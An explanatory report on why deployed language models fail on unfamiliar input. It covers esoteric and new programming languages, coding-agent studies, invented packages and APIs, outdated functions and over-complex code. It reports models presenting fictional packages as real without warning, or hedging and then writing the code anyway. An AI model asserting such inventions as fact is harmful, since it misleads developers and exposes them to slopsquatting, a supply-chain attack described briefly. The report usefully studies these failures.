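# How Deployed Language Models Fail Outside Their Training Distribution: Over-Complex Output, Invented Personal Details, Outdated Knowledge and Long Inputs

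## What "out of distribution" means when the training data are not public

A language model is a program that continues text. It reads and writes tokens, usually words or parts of words, and at each step it computes how probable each possible next token is, given the tokens so far. Developers train it in two stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus of web pages, code and other documents. During post-training, the developer trains it further on instructions, on people's preferences between answers, and on tasks with a reward for success. The model's training distribution is the range and frequency of everything it learned from in both stages. A request is out of distribution when similar material is rare or absent in that distribution, so the term is a matter of degree.

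A deployed model can draw on what training left in its parameters and on the text in its input. The input must fit in the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can process at once. Many products add retrieval, in which software fetches documents or search results and places them in the input before the model answers. With or without retrieval, a model can produce a plausible statement, name or function that is false or does not exist, which is usually called hallucination.

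When a commercial model gives a strangely wrong answer, users often conclude that the request lay outside what the model had learned. They are sometimes right, but because the developer keeps the training data private, outsiders can support this conclusion only with indirect evidence.

### Shift when the training set is known

Let P_train(x) be the probability that an input x appears in the training data, and P_deploy(x) the probability that it appears in use. Distribution shift, an idea older than chatbots, is any difference between the two. It matters most for inputs that users send often but that rarely appear in the training data.

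*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets, defines "out of distribution" for models whose training data are known. It treats data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals or code repositories. Each domain d has its own distribution P_d, and the training distribution is the weighted sum P_train = Σ q_d P_d, where q_d is the share of domain d. The test data mix the domains with different weights. A domain with a training weight of zero is new to the model. Often the weight is just very small, and the paper acknowledges that the line between new and rare domains is not always clear. For a model trained on much of the public web, most shifts probably involve rare domains rather than new ones.

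Their measurements show how much a shift can lower accuracy. In the Camelyon17 dataset, a model has to recognise tumours in tissue slides from five hospitals. Accuracy was 93.2% on new slides from the hospitals that had supplied the training data and 70.3% on slides from a new hospital. In Py150, a code completion dataset, a model trained on more than 5,300 public repositories predicted the next method or class name with 75.4% accuracy in familiar repositories and 67.9% in new ones.

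A drop like that may have a cause other than unfamiliarity. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that finds wheat heads in photographs, trained on European fields and tested on North American ones. If wheat grows more densely in the North American fields, the heads are harder for any model to pick out, including one trained there. To test for this, they keep the test photographs fixed and change only the training data. A model trained on both regions scored 63.3%, against 49.6% for the model trained without the North American fields, so the difficulty of the photographs does not fully explain the lower score. The same comparison would be useful in every suspected case of unfamiliarity, but it requires control over the training set, which users of commercial models do not have.

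Koh and colleagues also kept only datasets on which performance fell. They list real shifts that did not lower performance, including object recognition for driving in different locations and the rating of Yelp reviews by different users over time. Unfamiliar input therefore does not always cause failure, and models can also fail on familiar input.

Writers on language models often use the term more loosely. TAIRC's *What Distribution Shift Looks Like in Everyday LLM Use* describes a university that tests a model on clean English abstracts, after which one student uploads a scan with broken text, another mixes Spanish into a question and a faculty member submits a 70-page report. It also cites a study that links natural changes in users' prompts to lower performance. The inputs in these cases differ from those in the test but may not differ from the training data, since a corpus from the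 open web probably contains many broken scans and bilingual chats. The university can conclude from a poor result that its test was too narrow, but it can't tell what was in the training data.

### Unfamiliar inputs, unlearned answers and unfamiliar combinations

Users run together three situations that differ in what the training lacked.

In the simplest case, the input itself is unfamiliar. Shakespeare is a programming language whose programs read like the dialogue of a play. In *EsoLang-Bench*, a test of models on five deliberately odd programming languages, Sharma and Chopra (2026) counted 11 repositories under Shakespeare's topic tag on the code-sharing site GitHub, compared with 684,596 for Python. A model asked for a Shakespeare program has probably seen very few of them.

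Asking for a private person's birthday is different, because the question is ordinary and the model lacks only the answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had earlier separated arbitrary facts like this one, which a model cannot infer from the rest of its training data, from systematic facts such as sums, which follow a rule it can learn. Training on other birthday questions does not help a model learn a date that never appeared in its data. "Out of distribution" is a poor label for this failure because the distribution of inputs need not have shifted, although a rare name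 in the question makes the distinction less clear.

A request can also be unfamiliar as a whole even when each of its parts is familiar. Sharma and Chopra cite an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which models had to recognise convex functions, those whose graphs never curve downwards. The F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, fell from close to 1 at two levels of nested functions to about 0.2 at a hundred. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) reports a similar pattern for written step-by-step reasoning. Models trained on controlled data did well on familiar problems and much worse when the task, length or format changed, and leading large models behaved in the same way. It is fairly clear that the controlled models failed because the problems were unfamiliar, but this cause is only inferred for the large models from their similar behaviour. Longer problems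 are also usually harder, which raises the same issue as the wheat-field example.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says that training on a broad mixture of sources makes many subjects more familiar to a model, but that the task's rule, the prompt's style or a tool's interface can still differ from anything in training. A model can look robust only because the benchmark resembles its pre-training data.

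The remedy depends on the case. If the programming language is unusual, the user can supply its documentation. If the model doesn't know a birthday, it should look it up or say "I don't know". A long task may go better if the user splits it into pieces.

### What developers disclose

Each of these diagnoses contains a claim about the training data, and for a closed model nobody outside the company can check it. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of openness, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives the new average as 40 and lists training data among the subjects on which companies are most opaque. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, does not solve the problem. Alibaba and DeepSeek both publish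 theirs, but they scored 26 and 32.

Laws in California and the European Union now require developers to publish summaries of their training data. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no EU summary from any leading developer in March 2026. Enforcement began on 2 August, and by December the *GPAI Training Transparency* tracker, kept by a research group called the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), listed 80 summaries and 46 models without one. The group grades the summaries from A+ to F. Apertus, an open Swiss model, gets an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI put on the EU market in September 2026, gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

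OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives an idea of what those grades mean. The seven-page summary puts the amount of text at "more than 10 trillion tokens", the top bracket on the form. OpenAI names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which dated version it used, so outsiders cannot look up which pages that version contained. AIAL had criticized the same omission in other developers' summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Where the form asks for the most relevant domain names, OpenAI lists categories such as patent repositories and region-specific portals. A reader cannot look up a person, a programming language or a software library in a document like this.

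Researchers have two ways around this obstacle, each with a drawback. One is to train their own model. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) notes that truly out-of-distribution data are hard to define for models with such massive pre-training. It therefore trains a model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories that should contain no typing errors, and then tests it on stories that do contain them. The errors are almost certainly unfamiliar to this model, but the model is also quite different from a commercial system.

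The other way is to use the training data of open models as a proxy. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that handle images as well as text, estimates with 95% confidence that at least 90% of open models have training data that overlap with a set of its unusual images by no more than 5%. It then uses this result to support its case about closed models, which assumes that their developers collect much the same material. That is a large assumption, because OpenAI's listed sources include data from partners, conversations with users of its products and examples written by experienced professionals.

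### Public stand-ins for familiarity

Most people can do neither, so they rely on proxies, which are public quantities used to estimate how often something appeared in the model's training data. Sharma and Chopra argue that any claim about what lies outside a closed model's distribution must rest on these proxies. Four are in common use, and some are better than others.

**Repository counts** can be used to estimate how much training data exists for a programming language or library. Python has more than 60,000 times as many repositories as the Shakespeare language, and a difference that large remains informative even if the counts are quite inaccurate. The counts rely on topic tags, which repository owners sometimes forget to add. Sharma and Chopra hold that tags undercount all languages by the same proportion, which would preserve the ratios, but this is an assumption. Repositories can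 also vary in size from ten lines to a million. The more serious weakness is that the counts miss synthetic data, which is training text written by other models. OpenAI states that it uses such data for domains, languages and tasks where specialised material is scarce. Sharma and Chopra reply that model developers have no reason to generate it for languages without commercial value. This is persuasive for Shakespeare but much less so for a new library with paying users.

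**Mentions on the web** are a rough proxy for how often a person or other particular fact appears in the training data. Kalai and colleagues link this frequency to a lower bound on a model's errors after pre-training. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, one should expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Search results give only a rough estimate of frequency, because a search engine's index is not the training corpus. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, points out that nobody outside the companies knows how their crawlers choose pages, and that research on crawling suggests a lean towards older, well-linked, English-language institutional sources. A person with fifty mentions on recent Portuguese forums may therefore appear less in the training data than one with five on an old university site. OpenAI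 also filters its data to reduce personal information, which may remove the relevant line from a page that the crawler fetched.

**Dates** come closest to proof that something was outside the training data, because a model cannot have learned of an event that took place after its developer stopped collecting data. The evidence is weaker for earlier events. Developers state a knowledge cut-off, the date they give as the end of the training data, but different sources stop at different times. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI dates its web crawl from about March 2013 to May 2026, and says that "some data" came in as late as 6 August. It is unclear from the summary whether that later data covered an event of July 2026. Dates are also little help with questions whose answers do not change, as TAIRC points out for history and mathematics.

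**Length** is the one proxy that users can measure exactly, by counting the tokens in their input. They cannot compare that count with the training data, however, because OpenAI's summary includes the total amount of text but not the lengths of the documents or the number of training tasks that required the model to use a very long input. Longer inputs are also harder, because the model has more places to look and more chances to confuse one passage with another. A failure on a long input could therefore come from either unfamiliar length or added difficulty.

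### From a symptom to a cause

A proxy is evidence about the request, whereas a symptom, such as a made-up function or a bloated answer, is evidence about the output and may have other causes. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, sorts the faults of applications built on language models into fifteen kinds, of which out-of-distribution input is one. The taxonomy shows how many other causes are possible, but it doesn't include frequencies, so it can't be used to tell which are common.

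Habits learned in post-training may cause some of these failures. Kalai and colleagues observe that most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 25% chance of being right therefore earns an average of a quarter of a point by guessing and zero by abstaining. Developers who optimise for such tests reward guessing, and the model can then guess whenever it is unsure, even on familiar subjects.

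A failure that looks to the user like an out-of-distribution error may instead come from the prompt or the software around the model. Vinay writes that when a request is ambiguous, the model tends to settle on one reading without asking, and people then misdiagnose the result as bad reasoning. An application can silently drop the early part of a long conversation, and the model then behaves as if the instructions had never existed. An outside tool can also fail halfway through a task, or the operator can switch to a weaker model to save money.

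Chance also plays a part, because models usually pick their tokens with some randomness. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* points out that outputs too rare to appear in testing will still appear after release, because people use these systems at such a large scale. A single bizarre answer is therefore weak evidence of anything unless it recurs.

A small calculation shows how much the alternatives matter. The numbers are illustrative and come from no measurement. Suppose that 10% of requests are unfamiliar to a model, and that some symptom appears in 60% of those and in 30% of the rest. Out of 1,000 requests, 100 are unfamiliar and 60 of them show the symptom. Of the other 900, 270 show it. That makes 330 requests with the symptom, 60 of them unfamiliar:

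60 / (60 + 270) ≈ 0.18

Although the symptom is twice as common among unfamiliar requests, a request that shows it has only an 18% probability of being unfamiliar, up from 10% for requests in general. A user who blamed unfamiliarity every time would be wrong more than four times out of five. Even 18% overstates how often unfamiliarity is the cause. If unfamiliar requests are also subject to the ordinary 30% failure rate, then 30 of the 60 unfamiliar requests that failed would have failed anyway, and unfamiliarity accounts for only 30 of the 330 failures, about 9%.

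A more specific symptom would improve the inference. If it appeared in only 5% of familiar requests, the probability would rise from 18% to 57%. Knowledge about the request would help more. If a proxy such as the count of 11 repositories justified a starting probability of 90% instead of 10%, the original, less specific symptom would raise it only to 95%, so nearly all of that confidence would come from the proxy.

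The table gives a proxy for each failure and a rival explanation to rule out before blaming the training data. Needless complexity has no proxy of its own, and the best available substitute is the familiarity of the language or library used in the task.

| Failure | Proxy for familiarity | A leading rival |
|---|---|---|
| Broken or invented code | Repository counts; release date of the library | The language is hard in itself |
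| Needlessly complex output | Repository counts for the language or library | Habits from post-training |
| Invented details about private people | Mentions on the web | Tests that reward guessing |
| Wrong answers about recent events | Date of the event against the cut-off | Retrieval of outdated pages |
| Errors on very long inputs | Number of tokens | Software that drops part of the input |

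## Code in unfamiliar languages and libraries

When a model writes code in a language that was rare in its training data, its predictions come mostly from text that looks similar, usually code in a more common language. The resulting program mixes names and syntax from both languages, and whether it runs depends on how much the two overlap.

MoonBit is a general-purpose language whose compiler came out in December 2024. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) asked models to complete a MoonBit function that returns the volume of a cube. The prompt included the function's opening line, which resembles Rust, a much more common language. The missing line, `return l * l * l;`, would be the same in Rust or Java, so a model can get it right without having seen MoonBit. Names borrowed from other languages are more likely to mislead a model. MoonBit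 uses "Array" for what Python calls a list and "FixedArray" for what Python calls an array, so a model that carries over the familiar word gets a different data structure from the one the task needs.

Similarity to a widely used language can make up for a shortage of examples. Giagnorio and colleagues found that four models did better in Lua than in R in 11 of 12 comparisons, even though Lua has only 517,000 repositories on GitHub and R has 981,000. They suggest that this is because Lua looks more like Python. A language's repository count can therefore understate how much useful material a model has seen.

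### Five esoteric languages

*EsoLang-Bench*, the source of the repository counts for Shakespeare and Python, tests models on languages with no close relatives. Sharma and Chopra set 80 short problems at four levels of difficulty, from adding two integers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. Five models had to solve them in the benchmark's five deliberately odd, or esoteric, languages:

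- Brainfuck has eight one-character commands, which move a pointer along a tape of numbers and change the number under it.
- Befunge-98 programs are grids of characters, and execution can travel through them in any of four directions.
- Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- Unlambda builds every program out of a few basic functions.
- Shakespeare programs are plays.

Each prompt included the language's documentation. A program counted as correct only if it passed all six of the problem's tests.

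The top models solved all 80 problems in Python and in JavaScript. The best score in any esoteric language was 11.2%, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98 at its highest reasoning setting. It solved nine problems, all from the easiest level.

Adding three solved examples to the prompt made little difference. Sharma and Chopra report an average accuracy gain of 0.8 percentage points, but the scores in their results table imply a gain of about 0.25 points, and their statistical test could not distinguish the effect from zero. Feedback from an interpreter, the program that runs the code, helped most. The model received its program's actual and expected output and could revise the code up to five times. This method produced the 11.2%. Adding a second model to criticise the code doubled the number of model calls without improving the results.

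The kind of failure depended on the language. When GPT-5.4 wrote Brainfuck or Befunge-98 without examples, 15–20% of its programs broke the language's rules and could not start, while 35–60% ran but gave the wrong output. In Brainfuck, the general plan was often right but the pointer ended up one cell off. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70–100% of attempts failed before running. Whitespace programs contained visible text, and Shakespeare programs gave lines to characters the script had not yet introduced.

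Sharma and Chopra attribute this shift to the rarity of the languages. They argue that a model that has seen a little of a language can imitate its syntax but makes mistakes when translating an algorithm into it, while a model that has seen almost none cannot even imitate the syntax. The repository counts only partly support this. Befunge-98 has fewer repositories than Whitespace (86 against 125), yet the Befunge-98 programs mostly ran. Differences in grammar are another possible explanation. Brainfuck treats every character other than its eight commands as a comment, so almost any text with matching brackets is a valid program. Shakespeare requires exactly two characters on stage for any dialogue and forbids plain numbers, so it is much easier to write an invalid program in it, however familiar the language is.

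The same doubt applies to all the low scores, since these languages would be awkward even for a model that had seen plenty of them. Sharma and Chopra reply that models have solved olympiad problems and helped with open questions in mathematics, and that they remain accurate in less common working languages such as Rust. This reply is not very convincing, because success at olympiad problems is weak evidence that a model can keep track of cells on a Brainfuck tape, and Rust is neither very rare nor awkward by design. Sharma and Chopra concede that a firm answer would need a controlled experiment, for example with an invented mini-language whose complexity stays fixed while the amount of training on it varies.

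### The same problems with tools

A follow-up study three months later changed the working conditions instead. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave the 80 problems to six coding agents. A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files, run programs and act on the results. The two studies differ in several ways at once:

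| | *EsoLang-Bench* | Agent study |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Five | Four; Unlambda's interpreter was too slow |
| Tools | None | File editing, a command shell, a local interpreter |
| Feedback | None, or up to five rounds of interpreter output | Unlimited local runs, plus the number of hidden tests passed |
| Attempts | One program, or up to five revisions | Three submissions per problem |
| Earlier work | Each problem starts afresh | One session for all 80 problems, with saved files |

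GPT-5.4 took part in both studies at the same reasoning setting. These are its best scores in the original test and its scores as an agent:

| Language | *EsoLang-Bench* | Agent study |
|---|---|---|
| Whitespace | 0% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 6.2% | 98.8% |

Its average as an agent was 99.7%. That figure comes from the first of three sessions, but Sharma and colleagues found that scores differed much less between sessions than between agents. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 66.3%, GPT-5.4 mini 32.5%, Claude Haiku 4.5 24.7% and Kimi K2.5 11.3%. All six agents had tools, so tools alone were not enough for a high score. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test made from real bug reports in Python projects, the same agents all scored between 73.0% and 79.6%.

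When working in Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the two strongest agents often wrote a Python program that generated the code instead of writing it directly, a technique called metaprogramming. Nobody had told them to do this. On one easy problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck directly, and the program failed the tests. It then wrote a Python generator that produced 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, and that program passed.

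Brainfuck has no variables, so anyone who writes it directly must remember what each memory cell contains and where the pointer is. In Python, the agent can name the cells, write routines for arithmetic and printing once, and reuse them on later problems. The Python program then generates the long Brainfuck code without mistakes.

To test how much generator programs mattered, Sharma and colleagues made the two strongest agents write the target language directly. In Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 solved problems to 29, and Opus 4.6 fell from 64 to 27. GPT-5.4 did about as well when it wrote its generators in other languages instead of Python, solving 77 problems with JavaScript and 79 with Rust.

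GPT-5.4 had solved five Brainfuck problems in the original test. The rise from five to 29 reflects the other changes, such as unlimited test runs, whose effects the study does not separate. The generator accounts for the remaining 50 problems. It gives the agent no new examples of Brainfuck, so lack of knowledge about the language can't be the whole reason those 50 had failed. Much of the difficulty was probably bookkeeping, which is hard in Brainfuck for anyone. A model trained on a great deal of Brainfuck might still do it better, so unfamiliarity may be part of the cause.

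The Whitespace results are further evidence that the original scores don't measure knowledge. Sharma and Chopra had attributed the 0% to the scarcity of Whitespace code, after ruling out problems with tokens and prompts. As an agent, GPT-5.4 solved all 80 problems, and even Haiku 4.5, which scored only 5% in Brainfuck, scored 81.3%. According to the follow-up, Whitespace programs have to be generated by a script, because ordinary text editing tends to corrupt the invisible characters. The models in the original test had to write those characters directly, which probably explains much of their failure.

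A written description of the winning strategy did not help weaker agents. Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without it. When Sonnet 4.6 also received a small library of working generator code, which contained no solutions to the test problems, it solved 64, as many as Opus 4.6. With the same library, GPT-5.4 mini improved from 5 to 53. Haiku 4.5 improved only from 4 to 7, so it apparently could not combine the parts it was given.

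Together, the two studies show that a model can fail almost completely in a rare language when it writes a program in one go, but succeed when it can test its work and do most of the reasoning in Python. Neither study proves that the languages were outside the training data, and Sharma and colleagues explicitly decline to claim this because the strongest models are closed. A broken program in a chat window is evidence that a model writes the language poorly when it writes it directly, but much weaker evidence that the same model would fail as an agent.

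### Ordinary languages with little training data

Gleam and MoonBit are a cleaner test of unfamiliarity because both were designed for practical use. Giagnorio and colleagues translated 227 hard tasks into these two languages and seven better-known ones. Four models attempted each task ten times without examples or documentation.

| Training data | Languages | GitHub repositories, July 2025 | Tasks solved on one attempt |
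|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | Python, Java | 18.7–21.5 million | 59–89% |
| Limited | R, Lua, Haskell, Julia, Racket | 22,200–981,000 | 27–84% |
| Almost none | Gleam, MoonBit | 400–2,900 | 0–1% |

Even the counts for Gleam and MoonBit overstate what the models could have seen. GitHub held 560 Gleam repositories and seven MoonBit ones before March 2024, the latest cut-off any of the developers had stated. The Python count is about 31 times the topic-tag count in *EsoLang-Bench*, which roughly indicates how many repositories the tags miss.

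The middle row suggests that extra data matters less once there is a reasonable amount. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 84% of the hard tasks in Haskell and 86% in Java, although Java has about 120 times as many repositories. Accuracy drops sharply only in the bottom row. However, these results come from older models (GPT-4o, o3-mini, Qwen 2.5 Coder and Qwen 3). Newer models have probably been trained on more Gleam and MoonBit code, so the 0–1% scores can't be used to predict how a current model would do in either language. They are better evidence of how today's models would do in a language as new to them as Gleam and MoonBit were to GPT-4o, such as one that a company uses only internally.

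On two easier sets of tasks, the models solved up to 20% in Gleam and MoonBit. They did better in MoonBit in seven of eight comparisons, even though it was by far the rarer language. A plausible reason is that they borrowed from Rust, which MoonBit resembles, as they did with the cube function.

Most failures in the two new languages, Gleam and MoonBit, were syntax errors. These made up about two-thirds of GPT-4o's failures and as much as 90% of o3-mini's in Gleam. In the better-known languages the share was typically below 10%, except in Java, where it was about 30%. These results support Sharma and Chopra's account of the shift from wrong output to invalid programs better than their own data do, because neither Gleam nor MoonBit has a deliberately bizarre grammar.

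Giagnorio and colleagues also made the same kind of comparison as in the wheat-field example, with the test fixed and only the training data changed. They continued the pre-training of an open model, Qwen 2.5 Coder, on 28.3 million tokens of Gleam code and documentation, and did the same for MoonBit with 13.7 million tokens. Further pre-training can damage the ability to follow instructions, which a model gains in post-training. They therefore worked on the base version, which has not had the instruction training, and added the missing ability afterwards by arithmetic on the model's weights:

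W_new = W_base+language + (W_instruct − W_base)

The difference in brackets is what instruction training changed. Adding it to the model that has learned the language takes almost no compute, because it requires no further training.

Further pre-training alone raised the score on the hard tasks to 12% in Gleam and 26% in MoonBit, and adding the instruction weights raised it to 26% and 33%. Unfamiliarity must have caused many of the original failures, since the tasks and the languages stayed the same. The new scores are still well below the model's 71% in Python. The experiment doesn't show how much of that gap more data would close.

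Users who cannot retrain a model can add code examples or documentation to its input. Five similar code examples raised GPT-4o's score on the hard MoonBit tasks from 0.9% to 8.1%, and retrieved documentation raised it to 6.1%. In Gleam, the scores stayed near 1% with examples and 2% with documentation. The gains were larger on easy tasks. Examples also reduced syntax errors by 15%, compared with 9% for documentation.

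Examples helped much more here than in *EsoLang-Bench*, where they added 0.8 points, probably because a model can use an example to correct code borrowed from a similar language. Whitespace has no similar language to borrow from. Sharma and Chopra cite a similar result from Wang and colleagues, who found that examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8% in Pyth, a language derived from Python.

### Invented packages and functions

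A model can also invent a package, a function or both, even in a language it has seen millions of times. Packages are collections of code that other people have published, and most programs rely on them. Programmers install them by name from a public registry. The main registry is npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, and Rust calls its packages crates. The functions that other programs can call in a package make up its API.

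Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, distinguish such inventions from ordinary bugs. By their test, a fault is a bug if a perfect debugger could repair the program without replacing what it is based on, as when a loop stops one step early. Importing a package that does not exist is an invention, because the program cannot be repaired without replacing the package.

One study tested 17 open-weight models, with 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters, on 270 requests that no program could satisfy. Some were for a mathematically impossible algorithm, and others named a package, function or feature that does not exist. The models also received 91 slightly different requests that were possible, to check that they did not simply refuse everything. Claude Opus 4.6 classified the answers and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample.

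The models wrote code based on something false or nonexistent in 54% of their answers to the impossible requests, and refused or pointed out the problem in 31%. The rest were acceptable answers of another kind, such as code that silently corrected a misspelled package name. Rates for individual models ranged from 23% to 90%. The models wrongly refused only one of the 1,547 requests that could be fulfilled.

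In 66% of the inventions, the model presented the code without a warning. In 19%, it said that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible, and then wrote the code anyway. In another 13%, it solved a different task without saying so. The human labels matched these finer categories only 67% of the time, so the percentages are approximate. Hedging accompanied 29% of inventions by the three models that invented least, and 4% of those by the two oldest models.

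When asked for `dotenv-vault-lite`, an npm package that does not exist, 16 of the 17 models treated it as real. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model, supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest overall rate of invention in the study, said that another fictional package came from Microsoft.

The rate depended strongly on where the fictional name was supposed to belong:

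| Fictional item in the request | All 17 models | Five largest models |
|---|---|---|
| npm package (JavaScript) | 94% | 87% |
| Rust crate | 87% | 84% |
| C header file | 76% | 68% |
| Go module | 63% | 50% |
| PyPI module (Python) | 63% | 50% |
| Java API | 33% | 15% |

Each row is based on 20 or fewer prompts, so small differences mean little. The ranking is still evidence against the simple explanation that models invent more in rarer languages. JavaScript has nearly as many tagged repositories as Python, but the models treated fictional packages as real most often in JavaScript. Dasu and colleagues do not test why, but one possible reason is that JavaScript package names often combine ordinary words, so a new combination looks normal.

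Larger models were much better at recognising mathematically impossible requests. They invented answers to 32% of them, compared with 84% for the smallest models. For fictional packages, functions and features, the rate fell only from 88% to 61%, probably because textbooks explain why certain algorithms cannot exist, but almost nobody writes that a particular package was never published. Misspelled names are easier to catch because the correct ones are common, and the models accepted misspelled names only 14% of the time.

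Without access to the registry, a model cannot reliably tell a fictional package from a real one released last week, since neither is in its training data. The best answer is therefore that it does not recognise the name. Answering that the package does not exist would be correct in this test, but in real use it would sometimes be wrong because the package could be new.

The test also plants the false name in the request, so its rates measure how readily models accept a false premise, not how often they invent a package when the user has named none. Requests phrased as work on internal documentation led to invention 64% of the time, compared with 43% for requests phrased as questions from someone learning the language. The test included no closed models, so the rates may not apply to them.

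The requests that had a correct solution are more informative about everyday use. About 5% of the answers to them still contained inventions. MiniMax-M3, for example, called methods that do not exist in Java's standard library. Java is one of the most common languages in training data, so unfamiliarity with the language probably does not explain the error, though the particular task may have been less common.

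Lack of exposure doesn't fully explain why models invent package names, since some of these names appear in training data. For *HALoGEN*, a benchmark of hallucinations in several kinds of task, Ravichander and colleagues (2025) searched training corpora for the package names that models had invented. Up to about 72% of one model's invented names occurred there. A name can occur in a corpus without belonging to a package that anyone can install. It may refer, for instance, to a file in the programmer's own project or to a package from another registry. In such cases, the name was in the training data, but the model uses it in the wrong place. The 72% figure is an upper value from one model, so the share may well be lower for others.

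Invented packages can also be a security risk. An attacker can register a name that models tend to invent and publish harmful code under it, a practice known as slopsquatting. A developer who follows the model's advice then installs the attacker's code. Spracklen and colleagues, cited by Dasu and colleagues, studied 576,000 code samples and found that models often repeat the same invented names, so an attacker can predict which names to register. A successful installation therefore doesn't prove that the model's advice was sound. A registry search can reveal that a package doesn't exist, but once someone has registered the name, the developer also has to check who published the package and whether it matches the model's description.

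### Outdated functions and new versions

Libraries change after a model has learned them. Their developers may add a function, change what an existing one does, or deprecate it, meaning they advise programmers to stop using it. A deprecated function usually keeps working for a while before the developers remove it.

For a deprecated function, the problem is often that the model is too familiar with the old way of doing things. Suppose that the training data contain n_old examples of the old function and n_new examples of its replacement. A model that simply reproduced those frequencies would choose the replacement with probability

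n_new / (n_old + n_new)

If a library replaced a function shortly before a model's knowledge cut-off, the training data might contain, as an illustration, 9,900 examples of the old function and 100 of the new one. A model that chose between them in proportion to these counts would use the new function 1% of the time. Real models also respond to the surrounding code and to a version number in the prompt, and post-training can change their preferences. But a later knowledge cut-off does not immediately fix the problem, because examples of the old function still outnumber those of its replacement. Andrej Karpathy's account of building a small chatbot called nanochat, for example, includes a complaint about agents that used deprecated APIs.

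Functions released after a model's training cut-off are a clearer case of missing knowledge. *RustEvo²* (2025), a benchmark built from changes to Rust's libraries, found that models succeeded less often on these functions than on earlier ones, and that retrieved documentation narrowed the gap. Models can also fail on functions that predate the cut-off but are rare. *CloudAPIBench* (2024) found that models made more invalid calls to cloud-service functions that seldom appear in public code. Dasu and colleagues cite an experiment by Twist and colleagues in which future-dated requests led models to import things that did not exist.

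Languages can change too. MoonBit gained virtual packages in May 2025, so even a model that had learned some MoonBit before then could not have learned to use them. When Giagnorio and colleagues collected code for further training, they left out Gleam repositories from before the first stable version and MoonBit files from before 2025. The older code would have enlarged a very small collection, but it could also have taught the model syntax that no longer worked.

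A programmer can often tell these failures apart by looking up the function in the library's release notes. If an earlier version had it, the model has probably reproduced old code. If no version ever did, the model has invented it or taken it from another library. In either case, stating the version in the prompt and including the current documentation helps. Running the code will expose a missing function, but a deprecated one may run without any visible problem until the next upgrade removes it.

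## Code and answers more complex than the task needs

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a former researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, released nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that trains a small chatbot for about $100. He wrote nearly all of it by hand. He had tried coding agents a few times but found them "net unhelpful", and guessed that the repository was "too far off the data distribution".

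Karpathy described the trouble in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel the same month. Nanochat trains on eight graphics processors at once. Each processor works out corrections to the model from its own share of the data, and the processors must combine these before the next step. PyTorch, the library that nanochat uses, has a standard component for this called Distributed Data Parallel (DDP). Karpathy instead wrote his own routine inside the optimizer, the part of the program that applies the corrections. The agents kept trying to use DDP anyway. They also called deprecated functions, and they added try-catch statements, which intercept errors so that a program can keep running, as if he were building a commercial product. He wanted none of this, and the *nanochat* README describes a code base with no "model factories, or if-then-else monsters".

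Agents were useful to Karpathy in other parts of the project. They wrote some of the code that produces a summary report and helped him rewrite the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, in Rust. He explained the difference by saying that agents do well at whatever occurs often on the internet, and that nanochat is "a fairly unique repository" (quoted in Simon Willison, 2025, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). The examples fit this explanation, but the tokenizer task also differed in that he had a working Python version and tests to check the result against.

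### Agents that work and still write too much

Karpathy soon changed his mind about agents. He wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November 2025 and left about 80% to agents in December, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026). In a February 2026 post that Willison (2026) reproduces, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

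One of his complaints remained after the change. In January he wrote that agents bloat abstractions, leave dead code behind and write 1,000 lines of code where 100 would do, then cut them to 100 as soon as he suggests it. A few simple instructions in the file the agent reads at the start of each session had not fixed this.

He also set agents to work on nanochat itself. In his autoresearch project, an agent edits the training code, trains a small model for five minutes and keeps the change if the model predicts unseen text better. freeCodeCamp reports that he left it running for about two days on a 12-layer version of nanochat. Roughly 700 experiments produced about 20 changes that helped. *Auto-research*, by adlrocha, reports that together these changes cut the time needed to train a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. A second round brought it down to 1.65 hours.

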